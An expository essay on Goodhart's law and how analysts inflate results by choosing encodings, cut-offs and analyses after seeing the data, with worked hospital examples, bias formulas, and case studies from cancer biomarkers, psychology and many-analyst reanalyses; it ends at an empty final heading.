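# Goodhart's law and encoding choices: why thresholds are fixed and parameters versioned

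## What an encoding choice is and how Goodhart's law reaches it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become a less reliable guide once people base decisions on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, half as a joke, about the money supply. Other writers have since applied it to education, medicine, policing, university management and artificial intelligence. Most discussion of the law concerns people who change their behaviour to look good on a fixed measure. But whoever does the measuring has to decide how to turn observations into a number, and the measure can also fail if they revise those decisions after seeing the result.

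Those decisions are encoding choices. They determine which categories to use, which cases to leave out, how much weight each observation gets, where the cutoffs between verdicts fall, and which formula combines the observations. Every measurement requires them. Even a count of the unemployed depends on whether it includes a student looking for weekend work.

### A risk score from two blood values

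Suppose a hospital wants to know each newly admitted patient's risk of dying within thirty days. That risk is the target. Nobody can observe a risk directly, so staff take blood on admission and compute a score by adding twice the lactate level (in millimoles per litre) to three times the creatinine level (in milligrams per decilitre). This score is the measure, or metric. Lactate tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, and creatinine tends to rise when the kidneys stop clearing it. Staff flag a patient as high-risk at a score of 10 or more. They leave out anyone on dialysis, whose creatinine is high for reasons that may have little to do with the present illness.

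Every part of that recipe is an encoding choice. The two weights and the cut-off are parameters, meaning numerical settings inside the encoding. The cut-off is also a threshold, because it splits a continuous scale into two verdicts. A patient with a lactate of 2.5 and a creatinine of 1.5 scores 9.5 and gets no flag. Raising the lactate weight from 2 to 2.5 increases the score for the same blood results to 10.75, although the patient is no sicker.

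The hospital also needs to measure how good the score is. Its analysts test it on 500 past patients, 50 of whom died within thirty days. The score would have flagged 100 of the 500, including 30 of the 50 who died, a hit rate of 60 per cent. This hit rate is also a measure. Its target is how well the score will do on future patients, and it depends on all the same encoding choices.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

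Goodhart was a monetary economist at the Bank of England, and his professional memoir, *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), gives the background. The Bank wanted to know whether the public's demand for money was predictable. Goodhart's estimates, published in 1970, showed a fairly stable relationship for both narrow money (M1) and a broader total that included interest-bearing deposits (£M3). The Bank used this work as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. Lending and broad money then rose sharply in 1972 and 1973, and the equation for broad money broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

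Goodhart blames much of this on the change of regime. Banks were now free to compete, and they offered such good rates on large deposits that some borrowers could, arguably, profit by borrowing money and depositing it. The equation for M1, which the Bank had not picked as its main indicator, held up. Other developed countries had similar trouble, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen to watch.

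That pattern prompted what Goodhart calls a "jocular footnote" at a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), his account of the phrase and its later history, gives the wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart adds that he based it on some limited empirical observation, without deep analysis.

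The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea, probably earlier, from evaluating social programmes. He wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*). In one of his cases, a schools experiment in Texarkana, contractors who were to be paid by their pupils' gains in test scores taught the children the answers to items on the final test.

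The popular wording came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities, Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Keith Hoskin had written nearly the same thing a year before. Strathern uses "target" to mean something people aim at, such as an exam pass rate, whereas for the hospital it means the patient's actual risk, which the number is meant to measure.

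The three sentences differ in subject, though people quote them interchangeably. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, which breaks down when a controller relies on it, even if nobody cheats. Campbell's is about people and institutions, and describes an effect that comes in degrees. It also covers damage to what is being monitored: the pupils in Texarkana had worse teaching as well as meaningless scores. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) distinguishes Goodhart's sentence from Campbell's in much the same way. Strathern's names no mechanism, which is why it is so widely quoted and can be applied to almost any failure of measurement.

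### Gaming and tuning

Suppose the hospital gives a ward extra nursing hours for every flagged patient. Lactate often falls after a patient has had fluids, so a ward that draws blood before starting the drip will report higher scores than one that draws it afterwards. Borderline patients now cross the threshold of 10, though their risk of dying has not changed. This is gaming, in which the people being measured change their behaviour to raise the measure and not the target. It changes the observations that go into the encoding but not the encoding itself.

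*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) gives a compact model of it. An analyst fits a prediction formula to clean data, and people who face the formula later can shift their own inputs at a cost. If that cost grows with the square of the shift, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The weights are squared because each one has two effects. A larger weight on lactate gives a ward more reason to push lactate up, and it also makes each extra unit add more to the score. Doubling a weight therefore quadruples the bias that comes through it.

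The analysts are disappointed with a hit rate of 60 per cent, so they start tuning. They notice that patients transferred from other hospitals often arrive with treatment under way, which makes their blood values hard to interpret, and they decide to leave transfers out. Five of the deaths that the score had missed were transfers, so the hit rate rises to 30 out of 45, or 67 per cent. Then they try other pairs of weights, keeping the number of flags at 100, and settle on a pair that catches 34 of the 45, or 76 per cent.

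Neither the patients' blood nor the wards' practices have changed. Each step has a respectable reason, and the rule about transfers may well be a good one. But the analysts went looking for reasons because the first number disappointed them. If dropping the transfers had lowered the hit rate, they might never have thought of it. Tuning means choosing or changing an encoding based on the results it gives. It can happen without dishonesty and without anyone noticing. Part of the 16-point gain may be a real improvement, but the analysts cannot tell how much from the same 500 patients.

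Guarding against one of these failures can also make the other more likely. One defence against gaming that Manheim discusses is to choose the metric only after everyone has acted, since nobody can reliably game a formula that does not exist yet. He notes that participants may see this as unfair discretion and that it can lead to real corruption. Posting the hospital's weights on the ward wall encourages early blood draws, but leaving them undecided until the results are in lets the analysts pick whichever weights make the hospital look best.

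### Four ways for a measure to come apart from its target

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart failures into four types. In their setting, a regulator cares about a goal (the target) but can see only a proxy for it (the measure), and accepts only cases where the proxy reaches some threshold.

The simplest type is regressional. The measure is M = G + noise, where G is the goal, so cases with a high M tend to have both a high G and high noise. A patient's score may be high because the patient is very ill, or because a mildly ill patient's sample happened to read high, and the second kind of case is more common among the top scores than elsewhere. If G and the noise are normally distributed and vary equally, a patient who scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points above average in true risk. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this type as unavoidable, because every inexact measure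 has it.

Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The formula may have been a simplification that worked well enough in the ordinary range. For example, the hospital's weights might suit lactate levels between 1 and 4 but be badly off at 15. A different process may also generate the numbers in the extreme region, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its operating limit. The hospital's rule about dialysis patients guards against this kind of problem, since their creatinine follows a different process from everyone else's.

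In the causal type, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. Similarly, a drug that cleared lactate from the blood without treating the underlying infection would break the link between the risk score and the patient's risk. In the most direct form, which they call metric manipulation, the regulator sets the measure and changes nothing else, like a teacher who rewrites the grades.

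Adversarial failure requires another party with different aims. The wards that draw blood early and the contractors in Texarkana are both examples. The standard illustration is a possibly apocryphal story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

This scheme has no separate category for tuning, but most tuning is regressional, with the selection made among encodings instead of patients. Each encoding the analysts might have used has a true hit rate, on future patients, and an apparent hit rate, on the 500 old ones. The apparent rate is the true rate plus luck (M = G + noise again), so choosing the encoding with the highest apparent rate means choosing partly for luck.

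An analyst who deliberately chooses an exclusion rule to produce the figure the board would like is instead doing metric manipulation. If the analyst works for a company that sells the score to the hospital, the failure is better described as adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same distinction in their example of a teacher who rewrites grades, which they count as causal only if the teacher is the regulator and not someone the regulator is trying to control.

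### Whether tuning is Goodhart's law at all

One could reasonably object that tuning is just selection bias, not an example of Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote about a regularity in the world that breaks down when people try to use it for control. When the analysts change the weight on lactate, they change only the measure, and the relationship between lactate and death stays the same.

A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, raises a version of this objection to the whole regressional type. If taller people are on average better at basketball all the way up the scale, then height is an equally imperfect guide to skill before and after anyone selects on it, so the relationship has not collapsed. This seems right for normally distributed noise. In the example above, each extra point of score is worth half a point of risk, both near the average and far above it. Manheim and Garrabrant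 say in a footnote that their categories do not match what the original authors discussed.

The objection is weaker for other kinds of noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model, a measure equal to the goal plus an independent discrepancy, and ask how well the measure and the goal correlate among the top scorers. With normal discrepancies, the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of the goal, the correlation at the top can turn negative. The highest scores then come mostly from large discrepancies, and stricter selection makes the outcome worse. For such cases, they suggest that an overall correlation of 0.9 does not justify selecting a group narrower than the top 49 per cent, and that safely picking the top 1 per cent requires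 a correlation of 0.99995. Nobody in this model reacts to being measured, so selection alone can ruin a measure that has discrepancies of this kind.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also count overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. Overfitting is fitting a model so closely to the data at hand that it does badly on other data, and tuning an encoding is closely related. Writers on AI apply the law just as broadly. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) discusses benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare AI systems, and includes selective reporting, tuning towards the raters' preferences and training on leaked test items under Goodhart's law.

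Goodhart's original case also involved some selection. According to *Goodhart's law*, central banks tended to choose the monetary total whose relationship with incomes had looked most stable until then. We should expect a total chosen this way to do somewhat worse later, because some of its past stability was probably luck. But the loss of that luck would only bring it back to the level of the other totals, and Goodhart reports that it did worse than they did. In Britain, the Bank preferred £M3 largely because it could break its movements down by source of credit, and both totals had looked stable. Selection therefore explains at most part of what happened in the 1970s, and the rest must be explained by how banks and borrowers responded to the new rules.

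Tuning resembles Goodhart's law in that someone selects whatever scores well on the proxy, and gets the proxy's error along with what it is meant to measure. Unlike Goodhart's law, tuning does not involve a change in the world, so the hospital can undo it by returning to the first encoding and recomputing, which will give 60 per cent again. Testing on new patients will also show whether the weights scored well by luck, provided nobody chooses the weights again after seeing those patients' data. Neither remedy works on the early blood draws, which are already in the old records and will be in the next ward's records too.

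### Null hypothesis, p-value, false positive rate

To judge whether a result could be luck, statisticians use a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect to find. For the hospital, it might be that a new blood marker is unrelated to which patients die. Under that hypothesis, if the hospital flags the 100 patients out of 500 with the highest marker levels, about 10 of the 50 deaths should be among them by chance, since they are a fifth of all patients.

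Suppose 16 do. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is between 0.02 and 0.03, because a useless marker would catch 16 or more of the deaths in two or three tries out of a hundred. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the marker is useless, which also depends on how plausible the marker was to begin with.

Researchers commonly report an effect when the p-value is below 0.05. When there is no effect, this procedure still reports one about 5 per cent of the time, which is its false positive rate. Out of a thousand useless markers, roughly fifty would pass. This rate applies only if the analysts ran one test, with a cut-off and an exclusion rule they would have kept whatever the result. If they would have tried another cut-off after a disappointing first result, they were following a different procedure with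 a higher false positive rate.

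## How picking the best-looking encoding inflates a result

The analysts cannot tell from the 500 old patients how much of the hospital's 16-point gain was luck, but they can work out how much luck a search adds on average. This average depends mostly on how many encodings they could choose from, how much the encodings differ from one another, and how noisy each score is.

### The best of k scores

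Suppose the analysts try k encodings. The apparent score of encoding i is Sᵢ = Tᵢ + eᵢ, where Tᵢ is its true score and eᵢ is an error that averages zero. If the analysts had chosen one encoding beforehand, its apparent score would equal its true score on average.

The highest of the k scores is too high on average. Let B be the true score of the best encoding on the list. The top observed score is never below that encoding's observed score, so it averages at least B. But a different encoding, with a true score below B, may come top. The reported score therefore tends to be above B and the chosen encoding's true score below B, unless one encoding is so much better than the rest that luck never changes the choice.

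If all k encodings are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gap between the winner's measured rate and its true rate is entirely luck. On average, the gap equals σ times the expected maximum of k standard normal draws, which is 0.56 for two encodings, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. With 50 deaths and a true hit rate of 60 per cent, σ is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 7 percentage points, so the best of twenty equally good encodings would show about 73 per cent on average. The analysts' last step, from 67 to 76 per cent, is about the gain they could expect from luck alone if they had picked the best of six independent pairs of weights, each with a true rate of 67 per cent.

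For any k, the largest of k standard normal errors is at most √(2 ln k) on average. To prove this, let M be the largest of the errors e₁, …, eₖ, and let t be any positive number. Then e^(tM) is one of the k positive terms e^(teᵢ), so it is at most their sum, which has average k × e^(t²/2). Because the exponential function is convex, e raised to t times the average of M is at most the average of e^(tM). Taking logarithms and dividing by t, the average of M is at most (ln k)/t + t/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k).

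The ceiling is 2.45 for twenty encodings and 3.72 for a thousand, compared with actual values of 1.87 and 3.24. Most of the inflation comes from the first few tries, since going from twenty encodings to a thousand less than doubles it. More data reduces the inflation because σ shrinks. With 5,000 patients and 500 deaths, the best of twenty would gain about 4 points instead of 13.

### The chance of a false positive

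In significance testing, the same inflation appears as a higher chance of a false positive. If a marker is useless, each test at the 5 per cent level has a 95 per cent chance of correctly giving a non-significant result. The chance that k independent tests are all non-significant is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k. That is about 10 per cent for two tests, 40 per cent for ten and 64 per cent for twenty.

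More data does not help here, because a larger sample shrinks both the lead an encoding gets by luck and the lead a result needs to count as significant. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated twelve ways of searching for a significant result when there is no effect, with samples from 30 to 300, and found that larger samples rarely protected against finding one.

The formula assumes independent errors, but encodings of the same data seldom have them. Two similar pairs of weights will flag mostly the same patients. If the 50 people who died happened to have unusually high lactate, both pairs will look good for the same reason. Suppose any two errors have correlation ρ. Each error then behaves like a shared part, √ρ × c, plus a private part, √(1 − ρ) × uᵢ. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so it does not affect which encoding scores best. Only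 the private parts inflate the winning score, so the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With twenty encodings and a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.84σ, about what three independent encodings would give.

This affects estimates of how bad the problem is. Chalkidou, O'Doherty and Marsden (2015), in *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, reviewed 15 studies of whether the texture of a tumour on a scan predicts how the patient will fare. The average study tested 38 hypotheses on 44 patients, and from these counts they put the average probability of a false positive at 76 per cent. That is probably too high, because the calculation appears to treat the tests as independent, and they note that most texture features in PET scans correlate strongly with each other and with tumour volume. They also corrected the published p-values where they could, and none of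 those results remained significant, a finding that does not depend on the 76 per cent estimate.

### Searching for the best cut-off

Cut-offs are the case that statisticians have worked out most fully. Cancer researchers often measure something in a tumour and ask whether patients with high levels die sooner, which means deciding what counts as high. Many let the data decide. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, calls this the minimum p-value method and sets out its steps:

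1. Take each observed value of the marker in turn as the cut-off, and split the patients into a high and a low group.
2. Compare the two groups with a log-rank test, which asks whether deaths come faster in one group than chance would explain, and note the p-value.
3. Call the cut-off with the lowest p-value "optimal", draw survival curves for its two groups and report its p-value.
4. In most cases, put the resulting high-or-low variable into a regression together with established risk factors.

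Altman gives the false positive rate of this procedure as around 40 per cent and says a reported p of 0.002 corresponds to a genuine 0.05. In the fourth step, the same bias affects the comparison with other risk factors. The new marker is entered with the cut-off that makes it look best, so it often looks more important than variables that nobody has tuned.

Searching through hundreds of cut-offs can give a false positive rate of about 40 per cent, the same as ten independent tests. The rate is no higher because moving the cut-off past one patient moves only that patient between groups, so neighbouring tests are nearly identical. Polley and Dignam (2021), in *Statistical Considerations in the Evaluation of Continuous Biomarkers*, simulated a useless marker in 300 patients. They got a false positive 37.3 per cent of the time when they tried 50 cut-offs, and only 43.3 per cent when they tried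 300.

Because the pattern of correlation is known, a correction is possible. Lausen and Schumacher published one in 1992, and Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor after Selection*, give it as

corrected p = φ(z) × (z − 1/z) × ln[(1 − ε)²/ε²] + 4φ(z)/z.

Here z is the standard normal value that matches the smallest p-value (1.96 for a p of 0.05, for example), φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point, and ε is the share of patients at each end of the range whose values the analyst did not consider as cut-offs. The formula treats the search as continuous, so it accounts for how much of the range the search covered rather than the number of cut-offs.

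Holländer and colleagues applied the formula to data on 109 breast cancer patients and their S-phase fraction, the percentage of tumour cells that are copying their DNA. The best cut-off was 10.7 per cent, with a p-value of 0.007. They had searched between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so ε is 0.1 and the corrected p-value is 0.123. If they had searched between the 5th and 95th percentiles and found the same minimum p-value, the corrected p-value would have been 0.16.

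They then shuffled the S-phase values at random among the patients, which breaks any link with survival, and repeated the search. It found a "significant" cut-off in 44 of 100 shuffles. After correction, it found one in 5, which is what a 5 per cent test should give. This is a clean check because the data are real and the right answer is known.

For ε = 0.1 and p-values between 0.0001 and 0.1, Chalkidou and colleagues used a shorter version in their review: corrected p = −1.63 × p × (1 + 2.35 ln p). Altman's letter includes a published example. In 1997 Dettmar and colleagues searched for the cut-off for the marker Ki-67 in breast cancer and reported p = 0.0224. The natural logarithm of 0.0224 is −3.80, so the term in brackets is −7.93 and the corrected p-value is 0.29. Their p-value for S-phase fraction, which they had called the strongest prognostic factor, rises from 0.0028 to 0.06.

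The search also exaggerates the size of an effect, and correcting the p-value does not fix this. In the shuffled data, where the true effect was zero, Holländer and colleagues found no estimates close to zero, because the search never selects a cut-off that shows no difference. They reduce the bias by shrinking the estimate and repeating the whole search on resampled data. For the real patients, this changed the relative risk from 2.37, with an interval of 1.27 to 4.43, to 2.10, with an interval of 0.74 to 5.97, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

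### A glioblastoma gene in three cohorts

The method is still in use. Laboratory work had suggested that a gene called TMEM164 helps glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, to survive radiotherapy. The supporting evidence from patients was a single comparison of high and low expression in one database, at a threshold the paper did not specify. In *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (September 2026), Donnini, Bellan and colleagues looked for a link between expression and survival in three separate cohorts. They first used the expression level without a cut-off and found no significant link in any cohort. They then searched for the best cut-off to see what it would produce.

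In a Chinese cohort of 104 patients, the best split gave a hazard ratio of 1.83, meaning that patients with high expression died at 1.83 times the rate of the others. Correction raised the p-value from 0.004 to 0.094. In a second Chinese cohort, of 73 patients, the hazard ratio was 1.79, and correction raised the p-value from 0.03 to 0.50. In the American cohort of 153, high expression at the best split instead appeared to protect patients, with a hazard ratio of 0.71, though this was not significant even before correction. The best cut-offs in the three cohorts fell near the median, at the 67th percentile and at the 25th percentile.

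Donnini and colleagues conclude that the effect disappears after accounting for the selection. That is a little strong for the first cohort, since a p-value of 0.094 is weak evidence of an effect, not evidence that there is none. The analysis without a cut-off gave a hazard ratio of 1.19 per standard deviation of expression in that cohort. If expression is roughly normally distributed, the upper and lower halves of the patients differ by about 1.6 standard deviations on average, so the expected hazard ratio between them is near 1.3. The search for a cut-off gave 1.83. The disagreement about direction is harder to explain away, because a real biological threshold should not switch from marking harm to marking protection when the patients come from another country.

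### Several small choices together

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, tested what happens when researchers leave several ordinary decisions open, rather than just a cut-off. They simulated 15,000 random samples with no real effect, starting from a design with two groups of 20 people, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave p < 0.05.

| What the researcher leaves open | False positive rate |
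|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

No single choice raises the rate much above two and a half times its nominal level. If the four acted independently, together they would give a rate of about 36 per cent. The actual rate is far higher because the researcher can combine them, trying each outcome with each treatment of gender, in each pair of conditions, before and after adding people.

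Simmons and colleagues also showed this in a real experiment. They reported that students became almost a year and a half younger after listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" (p = 0.040). This is impossible, because the ages were based on the students' dates of birth, which a song can't change. The published version left out a third song, a long list of other questions, and that the researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. It also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment p was 0.33.

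The 61 per cent is best read as the rate for someone who would try everything. Stefan and Schönbrodt found that choosing among four ways of treating a continuous variable, three of which split it into groups, added only about 5 percentage points to the nominal rate, whereas choosing among ten unrelated outcomes raised it to roughly 40 per cent. They note that their results depend on how much searching they judged plausible. All these rates apply only when there is no real effect. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, searched the text of published papers and found signs of such practices throughout science, but judged their influence weak compared with the real effects the papers measured. That fits the model, since a researcher studying a large effect will usually get a significant result at the first attempt and has little reason to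 try other analyses.

### One analysis can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a result can be inflated even when researchers run only one test, if they chose it after looking at their data and different data would have led them to a different test. Their argument covers the many researchers who would say that they never tried several encodings and ran only the test that seemed sensible.

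Suppose a hospital's analysts are studying a new blood marker that is in fact useless. Before testing anything, they plot its levels against the outcomes, and by chance the pattern looks stronger among the women. The analysts recall that hormones affect the marker, decide to study women and run one test on them. Had the pattern been stronger among the men, they would have found an equally good reason to study men. If they always follow the stronger pattern, their one test comes out significant whenever either group's test would have. With equal numbers of men and women, that happens 1 − 0.95² of the time, or almost 10 per cent, which is the false positive rate of running two tests.

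Gelman and Loken write a test result as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices about coding, exclusions and comparisons. A researcher who fixes φ beforehand gets the stated 5 per cent false positive rate. One who computes the result for many values of φ and reports the best is fishing. They think researchers usually compute T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose φ depends on the data. A p-value describes what would happen across all the data sets that chance might have produced, so it depends on what φ would have been for the others.

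One of their examples is a 2013 study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women near peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy counted the two colours together, but a difference in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. They defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the cycle and compared those days with all others. Another paper in the same journal that year, on fertility and voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis and that their choice of days was standard practice in the field.

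Gelman and Loken accept that the researchers were not fishing for a significant result. They argue that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, so a theory can fix the scientific hypothesis without determining which statistical one to test. They have no direct evidence of what these researchers would have done with other data, and it is hard to see how anyone could. But they can show that other options were open and that a similar team chose differently. That makes the stated p-value unreliable, though the size of the error is unknown.

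They do agree with another possible reply, that a paper should report what its authors found and not only what they expected, and they say that such a finding can still count as evidence. But the researchers can no longer argue that so extreme a result would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no real effect.

### Correcting for the search instead of preventing it

Because the inflation is predictable, analysts could search freely and correct the result afterwards. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which treats a result from k tests as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/k. The chance that at least one useless test passes cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is k × 0.05/k = 0.05. This holds even if the tests are correlated, but when the correlation is strong, the correction is stricter than it needs to be. For 300 cut-offs, the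 Bonferroni threshold is about 0.00017, while the special formula for cut-offs gives about 0.002.

This approach has merit when the search is explicit. In the shuffled S-phase data, a suitable correction can restore the 5 per cent rate. A search can also find something that a fixed rule misses. Polley and Dignam discuss data on a ratio of two kinds of white blood cell in 605 breast cancer patients. Splitting the patients at the median, which leaves nothing to tune, showed no significant difference in survival (p = 0.27). A search over 200 cut-offs used a different outcome, recurrence-free survival, and found a difference that remained highly significant after correction. Fitting a smooth curve with no cut-off also showed a strong link between the ratio and the risk of death, so the median split was the problem in this case.

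But to correct for a search, one needs to know which encodings the analysts tried, or at least how many and over what range. In the S-phase example, the corrected value depended on which percentiles the search had covered. According to Altman, many papers do not explain how their authors chose the cut-off, so readers may not know that a correction is needed.

Correcting a p-value for the choice of cut-off also leaves other choices uncorrected. *PrognoScan* (Mizuno, Kitada and colleagues, 2009) describes a public database that searches for the best cut-off for any gene and shows the raw and corrected p-values side by side, which is better practice than most. The user can still choose among data sets, outcomes and the probes that measure the gene. For the gene SIX1 there were 28 such combinations in breast cancer, and five had a corrected p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce one or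 two. Three of the five came from the same group of patients, so they are not three separate confirmations.

For a whole study, the list of possible analyses soon becomes unmanageable. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, count 34 kinds of choice open to a psychologist, 15 of them in the analysis, and warn that their list may not be complete. Just two options for each of those 15 would make 32,768 analyses. A Bonferroni correction would then require a p-value below about 0.0000015, which almost no real effect could reach in a study of ordinary size. In practice, someone would have to decide which analyses were serious candidates. Simmons and colleagues rejected this kind of correction partly because, without an explicit rule for applying it, researchers could tune the correction too.

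Forking paths make the list even harder to write, because it must include analyses that nobody ran. After seeing the pattern in women, the hospital's analysts would have to say what they would have done if it had appeared in men, in patients over 70, or nowhere. Even an honest answer may be wrong. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, asked researchers to define their cut-offs before examining the data and to consider familiar values where they exist. An analyst who fixes every encoding choice in advance has only one analysis to list, and the ordinary p-value needs no correction.

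## How far reasonable encodings of the same data disagree

An analyst can gain little by choosing an encoding after seeing the results if all the defensible encodings give nearly the same answer, and can gain more if they disagree. Researchers in several fields have measured this disagreement by analysing the same data in many ways.

### The Competitive Reaction Time Task

Psychologists who study aggression cannot let people hurt each other in the laboratory, so they use substitutes. The most common one for adults is the Competitive Reaction Time Task. Participants believe they are playing a reaction game against someone in another room, and that the loser of each round will hear a blast of noise. They choose how loud and long the opponent's blasts will be. There is no opponent, and a computer determines who wins and what noise the participant hears. Researchers treat louder and longer blasts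 as more aggressive.

A typical session has 25 rounds, which produce 25 volumes and 25 durations per person. *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) describes the many ways researchers have turned those 50 numbers into a score. Some use only the first round, before the opponent has provoked anyone. Others average all the rounds, or average separately after wins and after losses. Some multiply the volume by the duration, its square root or its logarithm, and others count how often a participant chose a volume of 8 or more out of 10. One team left out its duration measures because they had shown no significant effect, and argued that participants had ignored that option.

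*Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) reports that Elson found 157 different scoring rules in 130 publications. Most of the rules appeared only once, and authors rarely explained their choice.

In the 2014 paper, Elson and colleagues applied 13 scoring rules to data from three of their own experiments. In one of these, 84 people played a shooting game, either with a grenade launcher and gory deaths or with a toy gun that fired tennis balls. The p-value for the effect of violence depended heavily on the score:

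| Aggression score | p-value |
|---|---|
| Number of high-volume blasts | below 0.001 |
| Average volume after losing a round | 0.045 |
| Average volume | 0.074 |
| Average of volume × duration | 0.099 |
| Average duration | 0.334 |
| Volume in the first round | 0.779 |
| Duration in the first round | 0.959 |

People who had played the violent game chose very loud blasts more often, but they also chose very quiet ones more often (p = 0.002), and the two tendencies largely cancelled out in the averages. Elson and colleagues conclude that the same data could support the claim that violent games increase aggression, reduce it or have no effect. The claim that they reduce it is the weakest, because it depends on a count of quiet blasts that was not among the 13 rules. The count of loud blasts would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 13 tests, so it is probably not just the most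 extreme of 13 chance results. More likely the rules measure different things, since an average can miss a tendency to choose extremes.

In a second experiment, with 214 people, none of the 13 rules gave a significant result. In the third, 76 people won or lost a football video game, and one of the six applicable rules gave a significant effect (p = 0.043). A researcher hoping for a positive finding could therefore have reported a significant effect in two of the three experiments.

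*The competitive reaction time task* (2019) defends the method, arguing that flexible scoring lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses and that there is little evidence of misuse. The data support some flexibility. In the experiment with 214 people, the opponent's previous blast explained about a third of the variation in what participants chose next. A first-round score therefore measures unprovoked aggression, while an average over later rounds partly measures retaliation. Lobbestael and colleagues found the same division in data from 423 people, where the settings before and after the first blast formed two distinct factors. These findings justify using two separate scores, but they don't justify using 157.

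Hyatt, Chester and colleagues (2019), in *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms*, reanalysed four samples, with 600 people in total, to test how much the choice of scoring rule affects the relationships between personality traits and aggression. The relationships varied only modestly. They were most consistent for traits that are more generally related to laboratory aggression, such as psychopathy.

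These results are compatible with those of Elson and colleagues. Most sensible scores will detect a trait's relationship to aggression when it is clear, but when an effect is close to zero, small differences between scores can decide whether it counts as significant. Hyatt still treats the problem as unsettled, writing in *A Morally Driven Case for Increasing Methodological Rigor in Aggression Science* that the choice of score "can meaningfully change conclusions".

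### Many analysts, one data set

Scoring is only one of the choices in an analysis. To see the combined effect of all of them, researchers can give the same data and question to many independent teams. In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, as *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recounts. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that expertise did not explain the differences. Because nobody knows the right answer in such a study, as that paper also points out, the results don't show which teams were wrong.

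The organisers of these studies may also pick unusually contentious questions. To avoid this, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026) used a stratified random sample of 100 papers published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts tested one claim from each paper on the original data, using whatever method they judged best. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

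Where possible, the team converted each effect size to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. Only 34 per cent of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original, and 57 per cent were within 0.20. The analysts agreed with the original paper more often on conclusions, reaching the same one in 74 per cent of reanalyses. They found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24 per cent, and the opposite effect in 2 per cent.

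All the analysts supported the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. Unanimity is a strict standard. If five analysts each independently had a 74 per cent chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree with it only 22 per cent of the time. More than half of the analysts supported the original for 80 of the claims, so a typical alternative analysis would probably support most of the 100 claims. But for 66 claims, at least one analyst reached a different conclusion, and a researcher who preferred that conclusion could have chosen the same analysis.

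Claims from experiments were more robust than claims from observational data, perhaps because experiments leave fewer choices open. The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original papers. We would expect this if some of the original authors had chosen their analyses partly by the results. But Aczel and colleagues cannot rule out that the new analysts were biased towards smaller effects, or that some of the new analyses were worse. The analysts also had access to the original papers, which may have made their choices more alike.

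### Predicting re-posts

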